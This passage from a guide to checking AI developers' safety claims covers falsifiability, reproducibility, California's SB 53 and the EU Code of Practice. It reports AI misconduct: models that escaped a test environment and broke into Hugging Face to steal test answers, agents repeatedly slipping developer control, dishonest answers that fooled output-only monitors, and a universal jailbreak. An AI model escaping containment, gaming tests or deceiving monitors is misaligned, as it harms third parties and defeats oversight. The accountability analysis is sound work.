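| "The 3 March version of Heron 2, at default settings, refuses at least 90% of the prompts in a named public test, under the published scoring rules. If an outsider finds a lower rate, we will suspend access until we have fixed it." | A rate clearly below 90% | Anyone with access to that version |
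| "Heron 2 refused 94% of the prompts in our harmful-request test." | Test records that give a different rate | The developer, and anyone it shows the records to |
| "Heron 2 cannot give a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon." | One novice who gets such help | Specialist testers, once they know what "meaningful" means |
| "Heron 2 is at least as safe as Heron 1." | Unclear, since it may do better on some tests and worse on others | Nobody, until the developer names the tests |
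| "We found no evidence that Heron 2 can copy itself to other computers." | Records showing that the developer did find some | The developer, and anyone it shows the records to |
| "The risk is low." | Nothing the developer has named | Nobody |
| "We built Heron 2 responsibly." | Nothing in particular | Nobody |

Only the sentence about the public test contains answers to all five questions. It is also a modest claim, since a model could pass that test and still be dangerous in ways the test doesn't cover. The sentence about novices is a much stronger claim. Like "all swans are white", it covers every case, including prompts nobody has tried yet, so a single success would refute it. But testers would need expertise, access to the model and a safe way to run the experiment, and the developer could still dispute whether the help was meaningful.

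"We found no evidence" is a claim about the developer's search. If an outsider showed tomorrow that Heron 2 can copy itself, that would refute "Heron 2 cannot copy itself" but not "we found no evidence that it can". Failing to find evidence doesn't prove that the model lacks the ability, and how much the failure tells us depends on how hard anyone looked.

Suppose an attack works on 1% of attempts. Ten independent attempts would all fail about 90% of the time, so ten failures are almost no evidence that the rate is below 1%. But 300 attempts would all fail only about 5% of the time, so a tester who saw 300 failures and no successes could be fairly confident that the true rate is no higher than 1%. Even at a rate of 1%, attackers who made a million attempts of the same kind would succeed about 10,000 times. The calculation also assumes that the attackers are no better than the testers. An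 attacker with more skill or better tools may succeed at a much higher rate.

In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that most AI researchers want to show that a model can do something, and one good demonstration is enough. Safety researchers have to show that a model won't do something even when people push it to, and no finite set of tests can prove that for a system that accepts almost any input. Navaie therefore wants them to treat a safety claim as a conjecture that has to survive serious attempts to refute it. Another problem is that a capable model might behave well because it has recognised the test.

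A reader who sees "we found no evidence" should look for a description of the search: how many attempts were made, by whom, for how long, with which tools, and whether the safeguards were on. The reader should also look for what the testers were unable to try, which OpenAI included in its account of the self-replication tests on GPT-4. "We found no evidence" can be more honest than "cannot", since no tester can prove that a model lacks an ability. But an outsider can test almost nothing about the claim without a description of the search.

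### Are the weightiest claims the hardest to check?

Vishwarupe and colleagues believe that "the most consequential claims in AI safety are often the least reproducible". A result is reproducible if an independent researcher can rerun the test and see whether it comes out the same way. They call this pattern an "evidential inversion" and argue for it from four premises.

They start from the premise that researchers in the rest of machine learning disclose more as the stakes rise. This is their weakest premise, and their own ranking of five kinds of claim contradicts it. They rate ordinary results, such as image recognition scores, as highly reproducible and general capability benchmarks as only moderately so, although they consider the benchmarks more consequential. On this ranking, reproducibility is already falling as the stakes rise, and it falls further for safety claims.

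Their next premise, which is hard to dispute, is that safety claims carry unusual weight because companies use them to justify releases, satisfy regulators and reassure the public.

The third premise is that developers withhold what a checker would need. They sometimes have good reason to, since a detailed test of whether a model can help build a biological weapon might help someone build one. The argument depends mainly on this reason for withholding, because tests of more dangerous abilities are more dangerous to publish. In the ranking, reproducibility falls from low for refusal rates to minimal for red-team summaries and near zero for overall judgements of systemic risk.

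Finally, Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that results nobody can rerun are worse evidence, as well as less open. They cite research showing that differences between systems' jailbreak rates often come from how researchers measured success. They also cite an experiment in which models gave dishonest answers that fooled every monitor the researchers tried, all of which looked only at the models' outputs. A summary score would hide both problems, but someone with the prompts, answers and scoring rules might find them.

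The conclusion is probably right as a rough description. It fits the contrast between the smile detector's error rates and Anthropic's claim that Claude Opus 5.5 falls short of the company's threshold for novel weapons. But the authors based the ranking on their own judgement and did not count or score a sample of claims. They cite an index on which AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025, but it compares companies, so it can't show which of a company's claims are hardest to reproduce.

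Navaie's evidence has a similar limit. In a pilot study of ten AI alignment papers, Navaie found that none cited an independent replication, outside audit or external red-team study of its main claim. Navaie coded the small sample alone, and it consisted of research papers rather than system cards. The result suggests that outside checks are rare in general, but it doesn't show that they become rarer as the stakes rise.

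Secrecy also explains only part of the pattern. If a developer published every prompt and transcript, outsiders could rerun a red-team test and might well confirm the result, but they could still disagree about whether the remaining risk was low. More disclosure would therefore help outsiders check red-team summaries much more than overall judgements of risk. Vishwarupe and colleagues' three-tier disclosure scheme allows for evidence that has to stay secret but limits what authors may conclude from it.

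### Judgements that no single test can refute

A developer could reply that people often make reasonable judgements about risk without being able to name one observation that would prove them wrong. Scientists can't predict every detail of the climate, but they know a good deal about the dangers of global warming. Popper came to accept that scientists test theories together with other assumptions, and thought unfalsifiable ideas could be useful. A company that has weighed dozens of tests, expert opinions and months of experience with similar models may be right to call a risk low, even if no single result would change its mind.

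This is partly correct, because decisions can't always wait for the standard of proof that scientists require for textbooks. If engineers suspect a serious fault in an aircraft engine, the airline should delay the flight before anyone has proved the fault exists, because a needless delay does much less harm than a crash. But that example supports acting early on weak evidence of danger, which is the opposite of releasing a model on weak evidence of safety. Navaie's principle seems better here: the evidence for a safety claim should get stronger as the possible harm becomes more severe and harder to reverse.

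An overall judgement can also rest on specific claims that could be refuted. Lee and colleagues treat "the system is acceptably safe" as a placeholder for such claims. Heron's developer could say that its "low" rating depends on three things: novices do no better with the model than with a search engine, the safeguards stop at least 99% of a set of known attacks, and staff review flagged accounts within a day. An outsider with the right access could test each of these, and the developer could say in advance which failures would change the rating. Lee and colleagues found that safety cases often leave out the thresholds that would make this possible. A developer can reasonably say that no single test could refute its judgement, but it should still be able to say what the judgement depends on.

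### Claims that only a regulator can check

Another reply is that the public doesn't need to see the evidence if a regulator can. A claim that only a regulator can test is still checkable, because someone other than the developer can test it. Brundage and colleagues made a similar point when they asked separately what users, regulators and academics could verify. Vishwarupe and colleagues also accept this point, and use an invented case to show how confidential review might work.

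In their example, a developer claims that a model falls below a threshold for help with weapons, based on its answers to 2,400 secret prompts, which an AI judge scored. A confidential panel receives the prompts, the scoring rules and access to the model. It finds that the judge disagreed with most of the human raters on about 8% of a sample of 200 prompts, and that the developer ignored this error when comparing the result with the threshold. At that rate, the judge would have scored about 190 of the 2,400 answers differently from the humans. The developer also tested the model only with single, direct prompts, without the software that would let it work through a task as an agent. The panel still considers the claim adequately supported within those limits, and publishes a short statement of its reasons.

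A member of the public who reads that statement can't test the claim, but knows who did and what they left out. The reader learns much less from "We shared the results with the authorities", because the authorities may have received only a summary, lacked the experts to question what they received, or found a problem they could not publish. Vishwarupe and colleagues also concede that few people are qualified to review such evidence, and that some of them have ties to the companies they would review.

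Outside access can also be partial. When Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation of the model's cyber abilities, but key sections of Anthropic's risk report remained redacted. Readers therefore had independent evidence on some of the model's abilities but could not follow the company's whole argument. When a developer relies on a regulator to make its claims checkable, readers need to know which regulator, what it is entitled to see, and whether it has examined that material.

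## What California law requires in a card, and the penalty for false statements

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful AI models to publish a report about each one by the day they release it. The law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is usually called by its bill number, SB 53. AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, has the full text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* has the part on reports and false statements on a single page.

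A reader can use that page as a checklist. A card that meets every item may still contain no checkable safety claim, because the law mostly specifies which subjects a developer has to mention. The ban on false statements also gives the state's Attorney General a reason to examine evidence that the public can't see.

### Which models and developers the law covers

SB 53 defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, so a lightly modified version of a frontier model is still a frontier model. A company that has trained such a model, or has started to, is a frontier developer. If the company and its affiliates also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, it is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties.

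Outsiders may struggle to tell whether a model is covered, because a developer can keep its training compute secret, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. OpenAI also declined to write a card for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. That term had no legal meaning in California at the time. It does now, but a reader would still need the company's training records to test such a claim. From 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to these definitions every year and consider whether anyone other than the developer could verify that a model is covered.

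The duty to publish begins when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can test it or help develop it doesn't count as deployment.

### Seven basic items

Every frontier developer has to publish a transparency report containing:

- the address of its website
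- a way for a person to contact it
- the model's release date
- the languages the model supports
- the kinds of output it produces, such as text or images
- its intended uses
- any general restrictions or conditions on its use

A developer could cover all of this in half a page without mentioning any tests. Only the last two items have much to do with safety, and in both the developer states its intentions and rules, which no test result could refute. Frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less don't have to add anything else.

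A "substantially modified" version of a model needs a report too. SB 53 leaves large developers to decide when a modification is substantial and to explain in their safety frameworks how they decide. GPT-5.2 Thinking's score on one category of OpenAI's tests fell between December and July. To tell whether this required a new report, a reader would have to find out whether the model had changed and, if so, whether OpenAI's rule treated the change as substantial.

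### Four summaries from large developers

Large frontier developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from the model, the results of those assessments, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and what else they did to follow their safety framework.

"Catastrophic risk" is narrower than it sounds. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of three kinds of behaviour:

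- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 excludes risks from information that people could find in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of the same general kind. Large parts of a modern system card therefore go beyond what the law requires. A developer doesn't have to report error rates for different groups of people, effects on users' mental health or how often the model invents facts.

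A system card or model card that contains the required information counts as compliance, so developers don't need to write a separate document. The law doesn't define how detailed a summary has to be. The table shows a short and a longer version of each summary that the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from the previous section, could write. The short versions would probably comply, although a court might eventually demand more.

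| Required summary | Short version | Version that helps a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | "We assessed biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks." | The tests, the model version, the number of attempts and whether the safeguards were on |
| Results | "Heron 2 did not reach our thresholds." | The scores, and the score that would have crossed each threshold |
| Outside evaluators | "Outside experts took part." | Who they were, how long they had, which version they tested and what they could not try |
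| Other steps under the framework | "Our safety board approved the release." | Each step the framework requires, with the date on which the developer completed it |

A developer that used no outside evaluators could presumably write "none" and comply, since the law requires only the extent of their involvement.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for a hearing on 11 September 2025, says the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures". It also criticizes model cards for varying so widely in depth that some models can falsely appear safer than others. The bill does little about this, because it only encourages developers to match the best practice in their industry.

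Some developers disclose far more than the law requires. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published a month after the law took effect, reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute took about ten hours to develop a universal jailbreak for this coding model, meaning one that gets past its safeguards on many different requests. With up to 200 tries per request, the jailbreak worked on 77.8% of a set of forbidden cybersecurity requests that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI could probably have complied by writing that a government institute had tested the safeguards, without disclosing that the testers got past them.

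### Redactions and confidential reports

SB 53 lets developers redact a published document when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing the protected information, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

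Nobody outside the company automatically receives the text it redacts. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General request unredacted copies of the records it required. SB 53 has no such provision, so the Attorney General would have to rely on other powers, such as a subpoena.

A developer can also avoid the redaction rule by leaving details out of the summary. If the summary omits how many attempts the testers made, the developer has nothing to redact or justify. A marked redaction is better for a reader than an unmarked omission, because it at least shows that the evidence exists and that somebody could ask for it.

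Large developers also have to assess risks from models they use internally, which may be more capable than anything they have released. They send a summary of these assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) instead of putting them in a card. They do this every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they set. The agency receives the summaries, along with reports of serious incidents, through the confidential portal described in Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The public can't get the summaries through a records request, and the agency must limit access to staff who need the information.

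This gives someone other than the developer a partial look at the claims. SB 53 doesn't give the agency the power to demand the full assessment behind a summary, or require it to test anything. From 2027, the agency must report each year on the incidents it has reviewed, with the companies' names removed. SB 53 doesn't require a similar report on risk from internal use.

An AI model can cause harm before SB 53 requires a transparency report for it, as an incident in July 2026 showed. Two OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had just released. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the other was more capable. OpenAI had not released that model, so the law did not yet require a report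 for it. OpenAI has since asked California to amend the law. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that the company wants developers to be required to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could break through a third party's security.

### What the legislature took out

SB 53 was stricter before its last round of amendments. The committee's analysis lists the changes, of which these affect cards and false statements most:

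| Earlier version of the bill | The law |
|---|---|
| Independent audits from 2030 | No audits |
| Public disclosure of risk assessments for internal models | Confidential summaries to the Office of Emergency Services |
| Ban on false or misleading statements | The same ban, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith |
| Penalties of up to $10 million | Penalties of up to $1 million |
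| "Large" developers start at $100 million in revenue | They start at $500 million |
| Whistleblower protection includes contractors | It covers only employees |

The staff wrote that the changes were meant to "address opposition concerns". *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says more bluntly that lobbying by the technology industry weakened the law. Anthropic supported the bill, and not every company wanted it weakened.

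Dropping the audits did more than any other change to make cards hard to check. An auditor with access to the developer's records could have found out whether the summaries matched the evidence, even if the evidence had to stay secret. Under the final law, the developer publishes a summary and the Attorney General can sue if it is false, but no independent person routinely compares the summary with the evidence.

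California has since moved slightly back towards audits. On 9 September 2026, Newsom signed SB 813, which sets criteria for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), the register must exist by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may carry out the audits it covers. These laws regulate who may audit but, as Xinhua describes them, don't require frontier developers to hire an auditor.

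### The ban on false statements

Under SB 53, no frontier developer may make a statement that is "materially false or misleading" about the catastrophic risks its models pose or the way it manages them. The law also forbids a large frontier developer from making such a statement about whether it has implemented and complied with its safety framework. Both rules also apply outside cards, so a statement in a blog post or interview could break them.

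The word "misleading" matters because a true statement can still give readers the wrong idea. If Heron's developer ran ten tests for help with biological weapons and reported only the one that Heron passed, every word of the report could be accurate. The word "materially" should exclude trivial errors, such as a wrong decimal place that would not change anyone's view of the risk.

The ban doesn't apply to a statement that was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. If an executive sincerely believed a model was safe but had ignored the company's own test results, claiming it was safe might be in good faith but still unreasonable.

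The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and the amount depends on how serious the violation was. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. SB 53 doesn't specify how to count violations, so a court might have to decide whether a card that repeats one false claim on five pages contains one violation or five.

The penalty applies only to large frontier developers. The ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also covers smaller frontier developers, but SB 53 sets no fine for them if they break it. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, so a customer or rival laboratory that finds a false claim has to persuade the state to act.

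The Attorney General may well hear about a false statement from somebody inside the company. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents when they report to the Attorney General that their employer has broken the law, if they have reasonable cause to believe it has. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. These employees can see the raw results behind a card's summary, so they are among the few people who could notice if it was misleading.

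### Proving that two common sentences are false

Suppose Heron's developer is a large frontier developer and its card contains the sentences "We followed our framework" and "The risk is low". If the Attorney General sued over either sentence under the false-statement rule, the case would be civil and the penalty would be a fine. To win, the Attorney General would have to show that the sentence was materially false or misleading and deal with the good-faith exception. SB 53 doesn't specify which side has to prove good faith.

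"We followed our framework" is the easier sentence to test. Suppose the framework promises that outside experts will spend at least 200 hours testing any model that reaches a certain threshold. Heron 2 reached the threshold, but the experts' timesheets total 40 hours. The Attorney General could show that the sentence was false by comparing the public framework with the timesheets. The false statement would also be material if readers relied on the outside testing when they judged the release, which seems likely.

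The developer could still say that a manager had misread the timesheets and honestly believed the testing was complete. If that belief was reasonable, the good-faith exception would spare the developer a penalty for the sentence. But SB 53 separately penalises a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework, and the exception doesn't apply to that rule, so the developer could still face a penalty over the incomplete testing.

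If the framework had promised only "appropriate outside testing", the Attorney General would find it much harder to prove a violation, because the developer could argue that 40 hours was appropriate. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, which are harder to enforce.

The statement "the risk is low" is harder to prove false, because the Attorney General first has to establish what it means. Even a catastrophe wouldn't prove it false, since a developer that had estimated the chance at 1 in 1,000 could still have been right.

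The best evidence would come from the developer's own files. If its risk team had concluded, a week before release, that Heron 2 had a 1 in 50 chance of causing more than 50 deaths within a year, a court could find the sentence misleading. The developer might reply that it considers 2% low, but few readers would understand the word that way. If the team had honestly estimated the chance at 1 in a million, the developer would have a strong defence even if outside experts thought the true figure was far higher.

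In practice, a case about the statement "the risk is low" would mostly test whether the developer reasonably believed it. That discourages a company from publishing one rating and keeping a worse one private, but it doesn't tell the public whether the published rating is correct.

The ban may also encourage vagueness, because the Attorney General can check "we put the yearly risk below 1 in 10,000" against a developer's internal documents more easily than "the risk is low." The good-faith exception should reassure honest developers that they can safely make specific claims, but company lawyers tend to be cautious, and SB 53 doesn't reward precision.

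### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public dispute over SB 53 began in February 2026, within days of the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI treated this model as its first to reach the "High" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that reaching the threshold triggered a requirement for safeguards against the model misbehaving inside OpenAI, for example by deceiving staff or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. Nolan (2026) reported the allegation and OpenAI's response in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

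OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It had already called the framework's wording "ambiguous" in the system card, and said it had meant to require these safeguards only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could do that.

Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project added that OpenAI could not be sure the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks alone.

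OpenAI admits in its card that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on stand-ins such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also admits that its monitoring of internal use would not have been adequate for the formal report on safeguards, because the monitoring checked the model's activity afterwards and could not stop harm as it happened. If the framework did require the extra safeguards, these admissions would make it hard for OpenAI to argue that it had them in place.

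The dispute therefore depends mainly on what the framework meant in February, and less on how autonomous the model was. Outsiders can study the framework's wording because it is public, but to judge the model's autonomy they have only OpenAI's stand-in tests and the judgement of its staff. OpenAI's reading is possible, but a developer has considerable freedom if it can settle what its rules mean in the same document that announces a release. If OpenAI had materially changed the framework, SB 53 would have required it to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days.

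Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. California appears not to have imposed any penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026.

Johnston raised the subject again after the Hugging Face attack. The models involved had reportedly worked independently for days, and he asked where the safeguards were now. That is a fair question about those models, but the attack doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability five months earlier. He and other critics also argued that the attack met the framework's "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had worked out suitable safeguards. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. Johnston conceded that the definition is open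 to dispute, because it refers to exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face may not have been severe enough.

OpenAI chooses what goes into its framework, but California now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they write. Nolan's July article describes the framework as a voluntary commitment, which in California is true only of its contents.

### California's suit against OpenAI

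On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. About 700 AI agents took part in the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

The suit does not appear to rest on SB 53. The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance law. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. That is the penalty under that law, and it is far below SB 53's maximum of $1 million. Because the Unfair Competition Law covers unlawful business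 practices, the state could still cite a breach of SB 53 as an example of one.

The complaint's opening pages challenge broader assurances and don't mention a system card either. Bonta alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments they could not break out of, while failing to follow its own internal policies. These allegations closely resemble the two kinds of false statement that SB 53 forbids, which concern managing risk and following the framework.

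SB 53 may not have suited Bonta's case well. The attackers got into five customer datasets at Hugging Face, which is far short of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, although Bonta could have argued that models escaping their developer's control pointed to a risk of harm on that scale. SB 53 also provides only for fines, whereas Bonta wants a court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to.

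OpenAI denies that it deserves to be singled out. Its spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that every major AI laboratory has identified the same problem, and that OpenAI had responded to the attack with detailed technical and independent reports and stronger safeguards (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided whether any of OpenAI's statements were misleading.

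According to the complaint, OpenAI acknowledged to the state during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 of those incidents, so readers of its publications could not have found the total. A list of 27 incidents isn't false, but it would be misleading if OpenAI had led readers to think it was complete.

Even Attorney General Bonta has had trouble getting the details. He served a subpoena on 30 September and complains that OpenAI responded to his requests with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If he is right, it may take months of litigation to check a claim that only the Attorney General can check.

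### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York and Illinois have similar laws that take effect at the start of 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York's law will require developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028, a requirement that California dropped. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes this as the first such requirement in any state. A reader in California could learn more about a developer's claims from Illinois's law than from SB 53, depending on what the auditors may see and publish.

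California's rules may soon change again. On 18 November 2026, the state announced its "next steps on mandatory safety standards and oversight" (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), so anyone using the checklist should look for amendments first.

Congress could override all of these laws, and SB 53, by its own terms, does not apply where federal law preempts it. As of early December 2026, no federal law appears to have overridden them. In September, OpenAI was still urging Congress to pass mandatory national rules, according to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI backs slew of California AI bills while calling for national regulation*.

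## What the EU AI Act requires, and who may read it

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document far more about the safety of a frontier model than California law does, but most of this documentation goes to the AI Office instead of the public. The AI Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their own products. A reader of a system card can use the EU rules to see what a fuller account of the same model would contain and who is entitled to read it.

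### Duties for all models and for the most capable ones

The EU AI Act's *Article 53* requires the developer of a general-purpose model to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The AI Office can request this documentation at any time. *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, "as appropriate to the size and risk profile of the model", so the developer of a small model can write less.

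Companies that build products on the model receive a different set of documents. Under the EU AI Act's *Annex XII* (2024), these cover the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use policies, the release date and how the model works with other software and hardware. A company making a medical chatbot could learn from them whether the developer allows medical uses, but could not count on seeing any safety test results.

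The public gets only a summary of the content the developer used for training. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) have proposed a way to assess these summaries, including whether the information is clear and comprehensive. The summaries are mainly meant to help people exercise their rights over copyright and personal data, so readers could not learn from even an excellent one whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

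Article 53 of the Act also lets the Commission specify how developers should measure things, mainly computing power and energy use, with the aim of "comparable and verifiable documentation". The provision is therefore less useful for checking safety claims than that phrase suggests.

Developers have further duties under the EU AI Act if their model poses "systemic risk", which the Act defines as a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the amount in California's definition of a frontier model. Under Article 55, the developer must test such a model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The second part of Annex XI (2024) requires the developer to add a detailed description of the tests to its documentation, including the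 results, criteria, metrics and how it looked for the tests' limitations. The developer doesn't have to publish the criteria.

According to EUbusiness, the duties began on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to make models that were already on the market comply. These include GPT-4.1, which OpenAI released without a card in April 2025.

The Act has separate rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The supplier must prepare the technical documentation described in Annex IV, which covers the finished system, not only the model inside it. The EU has postponed these rules to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Until then, a customer can't expect a supplier to have an Annex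 IV file.

### The voluntary Code of Practice

The Act describes these duties in general terms. A Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the European Commission published in July 2025, explains in detail how a developer can meet them. Signing it is voluntary. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

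Companies that haven't signed the Code have the same legal duties as those that have, but they must show compliance some other way. xAI, for example, has to use "alternative adequate means" for transparency and copyright. An outsider can read the Code to learn what a signatory has promised, but there is no equivalent checklist for Meta, which hasn't signed.

Signing the code doesn't settle whether a company complies with the Act, either. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (safety chapter led by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act.

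The Code offers a Model Documentation Form for the basic documentation, which marks each item as meant for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model. When the AI Office requests items from the form, it must state its legal basis and purpose and ask only for what is strictly necessary. Companies that build on the model can ask for further information if they need it to understand the model's capabilities and limitations, and the developer should normally answer within 14 days. The transparency chapter is easiest to read on an unofficial website by one of the Code's vice-chairs, Zacherl (2025), *Code of Practice*.

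Signatories must publish contact details for these requests, so a company that finds a gap in a system card knows where to ask about it. Members of the public can write too, but the developer doesn't have to answer them. The Code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information in the form.

### What a Model Report contains

Signatories with the most capable models also write a Safety and Security Model Report, the closest EU equivalent of a system card. They must give it to the AI Office, without being asked, by the time the model goes on the market, with no redactions unless national security law requires them. If the AI Office believes that a signatory is acting in good faith, the signatory may submit the full report up to 15 business days late. In that case, it must send an interim version without delay, including its reasons for accepting the risk.

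The report must describe each version of the model on the market and how the versions differ in their safeguards and risks. That would help when models share a card, as Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 do. The developer must also provide the system prompt and the principles it wants the model to follow.

Every Model Report must deal with at least four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
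- humans losing control of a model
- large-scale cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, such as distorting the beliefs of a large population through deception

The Code covers harmful manipulation, which has no counterpart in California's definition of catastrophic risk. The Code also has no fixed minimum for harm like California's 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

For each of these four risks, the developer must define levels of danger in its safety framework. The levels must be "measurable" and describe what a model can do, and at least one must be a level the model has not reached. If a level depends on a phrase such as "meaningful help", the AI Office could therefore ask how the developer measures it. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case its testers failed to find everything the model can do, the model improves later, or someone gets around the safeguards.

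The Code is less strict about the final estimate of risk. Developers can express it as a range of probabilities and costs, or as a single word such as "moderate". A Model Report could still contain the sentence "the risk is low", but the information that has to accompany that sentence makes the report more useful than most cards.

### Stating what would overturn the conclusion

Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable. It also requires a statement of "the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification" would no longer hold. SB 53 has no such requirement.

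Suppose the developer of Heron 2, the invented model from earlier sections, argues that the risk from biological weapons is acceptable because novices do no better with the model than with a search engine, and because its safeguards stop nearly all known attacks. It could write that its justification would fail under any of these conditions:

- In a controlled study, novices with Heron 2 complete at least 20% more steps of a laboratory task than novices with a search engine.
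- Someone finds a jailbreak that works on more than 5% of a fixed set of forbidden requests.
- Someone steals the model and can run it without safeguards.

An outsider with the right access could observe what each condition describes. A developer that also meets the rest of the Code comes close to answering all five questions that decide whether its claim is checkable. The report identifies the version of the model, and Measure 7.3 requires an account of the tests and the scoring. The conditions show what would count against the claim. The named outsider is the AI Office, which can test the model itself.

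Under the Code, if one of the conditions is met, the developer has grounds to update its Model Report. If it then finds the risk is no longer acceptable, it must take measures such as adding safeguards, restricting the model or withdrawing it, and reassess the risk before going ahead.

But Measure 7.2 doesn't require the conditions to be measurable, whereas Measure 4.1 does require this of the levels of danger. A developer could write that its justification would fail "if the model's capabilities increased materially", and then decide for itself whether an increase was material. It also only has to list conditions that it could reasonably foresee. A company that had never considered that its models might escape a test environment would leave that off the list, perhaps without breaking any rule.

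Measure 7.6 partly makes up for this by listing other reasons to update the report, including serious incidents, near misses, material changes in how people use the model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the old results. A developer must also send an update on its most capable models at least every six months, with a few exceptions, such as when the model has not changed. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. Readers of a public card may have to compare two saved copies to find out what changed.

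### The evidence from tests

Under Measure 7.3, the developer must provide all test results that matter for understanding the risks, and explain how it ran the tests, what the tasks were, how it scored them and how it elicited the model's abilities. Where possible, it must also compare the results with human scores. For example, a score of 60% on virology questions could be alarming if specialists average 40%, but much less so if students average 80%.

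The developer must also compare the model's risk with its safeguards on to its risk when testers have drawn out everything it can do. The AI Office should then be able to tell whether a reassuring result comes from the model's lack of ability or from safeguards that someone might remove.

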